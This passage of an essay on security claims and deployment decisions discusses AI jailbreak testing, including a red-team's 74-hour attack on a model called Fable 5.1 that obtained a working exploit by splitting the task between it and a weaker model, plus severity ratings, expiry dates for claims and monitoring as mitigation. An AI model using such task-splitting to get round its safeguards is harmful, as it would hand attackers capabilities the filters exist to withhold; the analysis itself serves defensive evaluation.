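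The earlier null results still apply if Anthropic changed the safeguard only by adding a filter, because any request that gets through now would also have got through before. If it replaced or retrained a filter, the new one might let through something the old one blocked, so testers would have to check again.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the new model, and that this was still true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. "Critical" is the highest level on Anthropic's severity scale, so the claim does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, it obtained a working exploit by dividing the work between Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable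 results by themselves.

A severity rating can also become too high. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have given attackers a capability no other tool offered. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

Owners cannot rely on hearing about every stronger attacker, because criminals, governments and AI developers may have unannounced tools. A claim should therefore have a fixed expiry date as well as a list of events that end it sooner. Six months is a reasonable choice for the login server, because one of Anthropic's models failed to defeat Linux's defenses and another succeeded less than seven months later.

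### Giving a number, declining to, or naming an attacker

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system might ask for the probability that it will withstand a stronger attacker, because they can use that number directly in the decision. For example, if a break-in would be five times as bad as a needless delay, a company should deploy only if it thinks the chance of a usable flaw is below one in six. Estimating probabilities also shows which doubts matter most, and Barrett and colleagues found that trying to do so improved the safety case even though the estimates were hard to defend.

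The answer depends on a guess about the share of flaws that the testers cannot find. In the earlier example, failed attacks could lower the belief in a flaw to 9% if that share was 0.1, but only to 37.5% if it was 0.6. The company should deploy in the first case and wait in the second. If an analyst reports only the 9%, the person deciding may not realize that it depends on a guess.

An analyst who declines to give a number avoids false precision, but the company must still decide whether to deploy. If it does, it is acting as if the chance of a flaw were below 17%, even if nobody wrote that down. People can't challenge an unstated figure or compare it with the risk of another product.

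A claim that covers only attackers up to a stated strength is easier to support and check. But the decision-maker, who often has less technical knowledge than the analyst, must then judge how likely a stronger attacker is and how much damage one could do. People who repeat the claim may also leave out the limit, as could have happened when Microsoft promoted its certificate for Windows 2000.

Naming a bounded attacker is the best of these options for a published claim, because outsiders can check the claim and it doesn't depend on a guess about unknown flaws. The decision-maker also needs a range of probabilities for stronger attackers, along with the guess behind each end of the range. A range from 9% to 37.5% is wide, but it shows that more tests by the same people won't settle the decision.

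The company can also reduce the harm a break-in would do. If monitoring and a quick shutdown made a break-in only one and a half times as bad as a delay, the company could deploy even if it put the chance of a flaw as high as 40%, which covers that whole range. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5. It expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, so it added monitoring to catch attacks and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic acknowledged that this requirement hurt its relationship with customers.
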